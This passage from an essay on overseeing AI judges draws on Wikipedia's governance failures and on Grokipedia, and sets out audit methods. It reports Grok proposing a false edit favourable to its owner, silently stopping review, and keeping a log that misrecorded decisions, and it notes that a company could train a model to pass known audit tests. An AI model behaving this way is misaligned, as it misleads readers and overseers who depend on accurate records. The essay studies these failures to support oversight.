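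After they revised the scale, three editors rated each of another 100 articles, and they disagreed on 56. The main cause was that some editors very strictly applied a requirement that all but the lowest-rated articles have a source. Another revision moved the requirement up a level and relaxed its wording. The final model learned from 160 articles and gave the right rating 80.8% of the time, far above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common levels. The accuracy figure is rough because the dataset was small.

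Editors also collected odd ratings on a page called "strange ducks", and one of them discussed the new entries with other editors every week. Each duck led to one of three repairs, which would also suit the coding agent's appeal:

| What the review finds | What to repair | The coding agent's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule is right and the model broke it | The model | The rule clearly covers copies, so the developers correct the agent |
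| The rule is wrong or unclear | The rule, then the model | The rule doesn't mention copies, so its authors add them and nobody penalizes the agent |
| The rule and the model are both right | People's understanding | The rule exempts anonymized copies, so the overseer withdraws the ruling |

The reviewer should send an unclear rule back to the people responsible for it instead of rewriting it alone, much as the Arbitration Committee may not make policy by fiat. A language model can help with the repair. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a process in which a person points out a wrong decision, an AI redrafts the rule and checks it against the other rules, and the person accepts or rejects the draft.

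### Past cases as precedents

Rules like "be respectful" stay vague no matter how often people rewrite them, but past decisions can show how a group applies them. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposed collecting such decisions, with help from experts and the public, to supplement an AI system's written rules.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested precedents on two tasks: deciding whether to remove Reddit comments and rating how toxic posts were. People and language models were given either written guidelines or up to 15 similar past cases. In four of five groups, people's decisions matched the group's own more often with past cases than with guidelines, by 16 to 23 percentage points. For language models, the gain was 21 to 33 points in the same groups.

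For people, this worked only when the precedents were binding, meaning that participants marked which past cases applied and the outcome of those cases determined the decision. When the same participants decided freely after reading the cases, they did no better in those four groups than people with guidelines. The study measured agreement with each group's own judgments, so precedents would reproduce a group's prejudices as accurately as its good sense.

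Wrong precedents can also mislead a model. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a company's policy, a borderline request and three similar past cases. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six trials when the past cases were labelled "deny", and in all six when the same cases were labelled "approve".

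Across 65 requests, switching the labels on past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points. Warning the model that the past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to about 22 points. Three of the other six models also followed the labels, but the largest Claude and GPT models did not. Yao and colleagues chose close calls and near-identical past cases, so the effect on ordinary requests is probably smaller.

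Past cases can still bias decisions after their labels are removed. All six Claude and GPT models were less likely to approve a request when they saw unlabeled cases that clearly deserved approval. A guest's complaint about getting only ten minutes of hot water seems minor next to a complaint from a guest who had no water at all.

A store of AI precedents should include a ruling only after the time for appeal has passed, and should keep the reasons with the outcome. If a reviewer later overturns the ruling, someone should mark it as overturned and recheck the decisions that relied on it. The Arbitration Committee is more cautious about precedent and considers its earlier decisions without treating them as binding.

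*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) asks who should be responsible for developing "AI case law". The people who review appeals are well placed to write it, since they already have to give reasons for their decisions. The overseer shouldn't choose which rulings to include, because it could leave out the ones that went against it.

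## Checking the judges for capture and bias

Appeals, closings and source rules work badly if the people who run them belong to one faction. Suppose a faction supplies most of the administrators on a small encyclopedia and has decided which newspapers count as reliable. A critic cites a university historian, loses the discussion ten to two, and appeals to an administrator from the faction, who correctly finds that the editor who closed the discussion followed the rules. The article is still wrong, even though the page history, the closing statement and the appeal are all in order.

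Political scientists say a self-governing body is captured when a group controls it and uses its rules against their purpose. The clearest known case on Wikipedia is the Croatian edition.

### How a group took over Croatian Wikipedia

Croatian Wikipedia opened in February 2003. Between 2005 and 2007 its founders became much less active, and a second generation of administrators took over. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill reconstructed what followed, mostly from interviews with 15 people.

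For a time, an administrator anonymized as "Admin 1" was practically the only active bureaucrat, which on Wikipedia means someone who can appoint and remove administrators. Another, "Admin 2", built up a personal following, set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, and installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, who can see accounts' IP addresses. One of the checkusers later fabricated data to try to clear Admin 2 in an abuse investigation. The group also used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections.

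The edition had no written policy on blocking, and its page about administrators gave no procedure for removing them. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Others repeatedly deleted additions on LGBT subjects over technicalities of language or style.

The effect on articles was severe. The Ustaše, a fascist movement that ruled wartime Croatia as a Nazi puppet state, ran one of Europe's largest concentration camps at Jasenovac. Wikipedia's English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a "concentration and extermination camp". From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave the much lower death tolls of known deniers the same weight as historians' estimates, which a reader new to the subject could have mistaken for balance.

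The group had control from at least 2011 until 2020. Editors complained in public discussions on Meta-Wiki, where Wikimedia's communities handle problems that affect more than one project, and journalists in the region reported on the bias. By 2020, mostly through volunteers' efforts, many of the administrators had lost their positions and the worst offenders had been banned. The Wikimedia Foundation's own report, published in 2021, described the group as "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The report's author, quoted in The Signpost (2021), criticized the "evident failure" of the Meta-Wiki discussions to solve the problem and the lack of an adequate alternative.

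### Why the neighboring editions held out

The Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias are written in closely related forms of the same language and faced similar threats. Kharazian and colleagues propose that the Croatian edition was captured because three conditions were present at the same time.

The Croatian edition was worth capturing because it had readers on about four million devices a month, and nationalist stories appealed to them. The same was true of the Serbian edition. The Bosnian edition had readers on about one million devices, and the Serbo-Croatian edition had about two million but attracted people who were tired of nationalism.

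Croatian Wikipedia was also closed to newcomers early on, and promotion depended on knowing the right people. In contrast, a founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled making anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This brought in people with different politics, and one editor described the split between liberals and right-wingers as "really like 50-50".

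Finally, it relied on personal relationships. Serbian Wikipedia had written rules for removing administrators, and only accounts at least three months old could vote. It also had an active local association, Wikimedia Serbia, whose public work made a takeover harder to hide.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on very few cases. Only the Croatian and Serbian editions were attractive targets, and they differed in both openness and written rules, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Serbian Wikipedia also had about 75% more active editors, partly because more people speak Serbian and partly because hostile administrators drove Croatian editors away. The two former administrators the researchers contacted did not reply. An early version of Serbian Wikipedia's article on the Srebrenica massacre downplayed the killings, so escaping capture didn't make that edition neutral.

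The Serbian founder's approach would be reckless with AI agents, because one operator could run a hundred well-behaved agents for two months and then have a hundred bureaucrats. The written rules are easier to copy. No one who appoints judges should also investigate complaints about them, and it should be possible to remove a judge without the agreement of the judge's friends.

### The Holocaust in Poland

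A group of editors can shape what an edition says about one subject without controlling the whole edition. *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (Grabowski and Klein, 2023) accused a group of committed editors on the English edition of promoting a version of history favored by right-wing Polish nationalists. It argued that articles minimized Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews, and insinuated that most Jews supported Communism.

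Several of the editors published replies. PRCHiZ's *Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), a Polish web page about the dispute, links to replies by Piotr Konieczny, Richard Tylman and an editor known as Volunteer Marek. The essay's critics said it misrepresented ordinary disagreements as a plot and relied on the account of a banned editor who had harassed his opponents.

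That complaint is worth considering, because someone with a grudge will tend to pick the worst edits. But it doesn't affect whether a particular sentence matches the page it cites. The Arbitration Committee's three topic bans dealt only with individual editors' conduct and did not settle how far the articles as a whole had distorted the history.

This makes the English case harder to diagnose than the Croatian one. The accused editors didn't control elections or the Committee, and opponents could still edit. But on an obscure subject, a few editors who never give up can have much the same effect as a few with special powers, and the page history will show a consensus each time.

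### Coordinated editing and government pressure

Outsiders can also try to influence who edits. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned several Chinese Wikipedia administrators after an investigation into what it called "infiltration concerns". Kharazian and colleagues cite reports that the administrators had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint, meddled in elections and harassed other volunteers, in one case to the point of physical assault.

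In the United States, the accusations come from officials. In April 2025 Ed Martin, then the acting US attorney in Washington, sent the Wikimedia Foundation a letter accusing it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda on Wikipedia and questioning its tax-exempt status. The Foundation answered that its policies require neutrality and that volunteers moderate content in public view. That August, two Republican members of Congress asked it for records on coordinated editing, especially about Israel, including details that could identify editors whom the Arbitration Committee had disciplined.

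In India, the news agency ANI sued the Foundation in 2024 over an article that reported accusations of pro-government propaganda. The Delhi High Court sought the identities of the editors involved and ordered the Foundation to take down a separate article about the lawsuit. The Foundation took the article down and appealed, and India's Supreme Court overturned the takedown order in May 2025.

Some of the accusations of coordinated editing are true, and the Committee has punished editors for recruiting allies elsewhere. But demanding editors' names is a poor remedy. An editor who fears losing a job or a visa will stop editing on the subject, and the remaining editors will agree more easily. A government could therefore use such demands to change an article without editing it. Investigators can look for coordination in edits and their timing, as they do with sockpuppets, and ask for a real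 identity only when they have evidence against a particular account.

### Grokipedia, where one model decides

Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, controls the text of Grokipedia, so the site has no factions of editors. It opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia, and had more than six million by August 2026. A reader who finds a mistake can highlight the passage and suggest a change. Grok approves or rejects the suggestion, and a public log on each article shows the result.

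Grok soon began suggesting edits too. By early 2026 it was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of people's, so it didn't obviously favor itself. But its suggestions could be badly wrong. The US government released files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that mentioned Musk several times. One day later, Grok proposed adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him.

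People can persuade Grok if they work out how to frame their argument. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), the journalist Charlie Savage describes how another person, Belmont, got it to delete a false claim about Savage. The request that worked addressed one narrow point and gave evidence that the dates didn't fit. Grok also accepted Savage's own blog post as evidence. Wikipedia's editors would have been warier of a blog, but they would probably have taken longer than the three minutes Grok typically took at the time.

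Grok then stopped deciding on suggested edits to Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found none that Grok had decided after late April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were awaiting a decision. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the stop and found no changes to the text. If those pages were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at most about 0.6% of all pages had changed, though archives favor popular pages.

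After an apparent rewrite of the whole site on March 14, the log listed many previously accepted suggestions as rejected. On the article about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits were now marked as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. A technical fault probably caused this, since the rewrite had removed the passages the suggestions were attached to. But anyone using the log to check Grok for bias would have reached the wrong conclusion.

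Grok began processing suggestions again in late September, as CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported. xAI had given users no explanation for the five-month gap.

### Grokipedia's sources, accuracy and slant

Early studies found weak sourcing in Grokipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that Grokipedia had largely dropped Wikipedia's limits on sources and sometimes cited conversations with Grok itself. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, quotes a count in which nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles relied on sources that Wikipedia blacklists, compared with 2.0% of Wikipedia's. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia's were much longer, with fewer references per word. Some stayed close to Wikipedia's, but in the rest the news sources leaned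 further right, mostly in articles on history, religion, literature and art.

Evidence on accuracy is thinner. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him and none in Wikipedia's (Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). Only seven of the 32 seemed to be pure inventions. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Both articles carried the label "fact-checked by Grok".

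A single biography is weak evidence about six million articles. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) tested 1,000 subjects that people edit heavily on Wikipedia. A small OpenAI model wrote articles on them from memory, with no web search, and its articles were more factual than Grokipedia's. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Grokipedia, because any true detail it found that was missing from both Wikipedia and the researchers' approved websites would fail the factuality check.

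Two studies from 2026 measured political slant and got different results. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate articles on 1,394 government members from around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and more negative about those from parties that support gay rights, while Wikipedia's slightly favored politicians from parties that support gay rights.

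Grok was one of the four judges, and it too rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased than Wikipedia (an average of 0.42 against 0.38, where 0 is neutral and 2 is strongly biased). This makes the study's result more credible, since models usually prefer their own writing. But all four models probably learned from Wikipedia and could all favor its style. They also differed in strictness. DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so a company could make its encyclopedia look fair just by choosing the judge.

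Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a program that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. They applied it to biographies of 1,614 American politicians in November 2026. Grokipedia's versions read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for about nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the difference between the two encyclopedias was roughly

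shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology,

where ideology runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum, moving liberals left and conservatives right. But the shift is zero at an ideology of about −0.3, not at 0, so a politician in the exact middle moves right, and so do mildly liberal ones. "Stretched and moved to the right" would describe the result better.

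Koch and Posztos also looked for favoritism toward Musk's allies, but found no clear sign that Grokipedia gave extra help to Republicans in races where Musk's political group spent heavily. The program can't distinguish between an author who shares a politician's views and one who describes them at length, so part of the stretching could come from Grokipedia's greater detail.

### The case for Grokipedia

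Musk's main argument is that Wikipedia becomes an extension of "legacy media propaganda" if its editors accept mainstream newspapers as reliable and reject their critics. This is a serious objection, because the editors who grade sources also settle what counts as neutral, and the dispute over the "Gaza genocide" article was partly about which sources to trust. But the objection doesn't show that a single company would choose sources better.

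Grokipedia also covers things that Wikipedia leaves out. Adair complains that Wikipedia's article about him highlights trivial events and includes no criticism of his work. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find missing material and add balance. DiResta and Robertson say that many of Grokipedia's articles are thorough and well structured. Some criticisms of Grokipedia may be out of date. The articles about politicians that Vlahos and colleagues studied averaged about 15,500 words in the first release and 6,500 in the next.

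Another advantage of a single judge is that its owner can correct it everywhere at once, while Croatian editors are still repairing articles one at a time. But the owner could also introduce a bias everywhere at once. The Croatian group needed years and many accomplices to gain the powers that xAI had from the first day.

### An encyclopedia run by several models

A 2026 proposal would divide power among several models. A nonprofit would choose them, assign them roles according to their strengths, and give the most authority over moderation to those that had proved most capable and trustworthy. Because many people ask the same questions, having an expensive model answer once in public would be cheaper than having everyone ask a weaker one separately. The site would also give researchers a record of how different models behave, which might help them notice a model with odd interests. The proposal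 admits that the models could run up large bills in pointless edit wars.

Using models from different developers would improve on a single judge, though correlated errors would limit the benefit. The nonprofit is the harder problem, because whoever decides which models are "trustworthy" holds the same power as Croatian Wikipedia's only active bureaucrat. The nonprofit would need to publish its criteria, and someone else should run the tests. No one appears to have built the site.

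### Signs that an auditor could measure

The Croatian case suggests four warning signs. Some are much easier to measure on Wikipedia than in an AI system whose judge, rules and training all belong to one company:

| Sign | On Wikipedia | In one company's AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few people hold many powers | Count who makes the appointments, blocks and closings | The company holds every power from the start, so the count reveals nothing |
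| Reversals always favor one side | Have outsiders review a sample with usernames hidden | Submit matched suggestions and compare the decisions |
| Critics disappear | Compare block rates for people who complained and similar people who didn't | Only the company knows which reviewers it dropped and which ratings it left out of training |
| Articles drift from independent sources | Compare them with scholarship and other language editions | Compare the published text in the same way |

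None of these signs proves capture. The administrator who made most of Chinese Wikipedia's deletion decisions in 2023 may have wanted control or just had a lot of free time. One side may lose more reversals because it breaks more rules. Other language editions may be wrong or have copied from each other. Several signs together would be much stronger evidence, and Croatian Wikipedia had all four.

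Matched pairs of suggested corrections are the best test of an AI judge that outsiders can run without the company's help. An auditor could write 200 pairs, each with one correction about a Democrat and one about a Republican, otherwise identical and equally well sourced. Suppose the judge treats the two corrections differently in 20 pairs, and 17 of those favor the same party. An unbiased judge would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 0.3% of the time. The auditor should keep the pairs secret, since a company could otherwise train its model to pass.

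Tests like this can show that a judge is biased but not why. To find the cause, an auditor would need the model's instructions, a history of changes to them, and a list of the cases where an employee overruled the model.

### Which remedies would work?

An outside audit is the most useful remedy if it comes early. The Foundation's report on Croatian Wikipedia came out after volunteers had removed many of the administrators. A rule that triggers an audit automatically would help, for example when several editors independently report that the same administrators blocked them for criticism.

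The EU's Digital Services Act requires "very large online platforms" to assess the risks they create and pay for independent audits. Wikipedia is the only nonprofit, community-run site in this category, according to DEM-Debate's *Policies and Risk Mitigation Measures on Election Disinformation by Wikipedia*. Auditors should examine how a site makes decisions and leave the wording of articles alone, because an official who can order changes to an article is as dangerous as the faction that the audit is meant to catch.

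Rotating the judges helps only if the outgoing group doesn't control who replaces them. Croatian Wikipedia's troubles began when a new generation replaced the founders, and the new leaders then chose their own successors. Replacing an AI judge with the same company's next model changes little, because the company still writes the instructions. It would be better to send a random share of cases to a model from another developer and investigate any disagreements.

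Public logs make all the other checks possible, but the Grokipedia case shows that the owner shouldn't hold the only copy. Researchers discovered the altered decisions because the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, had saved the earlier versions. A company could also publish a daily "fingerprint" of its log, a short code that a program computes from the whole file. If anyone later changed an old entry, the file would no longer match its published code. But a fingerprint can't reveal decisions that were never logged, such as those the Croatian group made in private chats.

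Wikipedia's last protection is that people can leave and take the articles with them. Its license lets anyone copy and change the text if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. Many Spanish editors left with the articles in 2002 because they feared Wikipedia would start carrying advertisements, which it never did. Musk's company, xAI, relied on the same right to start Grokipedia. Anyone who wants to copy Grokipedia's own material has to accept xAI's license terms.

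When editors leave a captured encyclopedia, the readers who stay are no better off. Some editors who were tired of the nationalist disputes moved to Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia, but one person interviewed by Kharazian and colleagues called it "invisible" to most Croatian internet users. Leaving an AI judge is even harder, because a copy of its past rulings doesn't include the model that made them. An organization that relies on another company's model should therefore keep its own copies of the rules, the cases and the reasons for each decision. It could then test a competing model on the old cases before it needs to switch.
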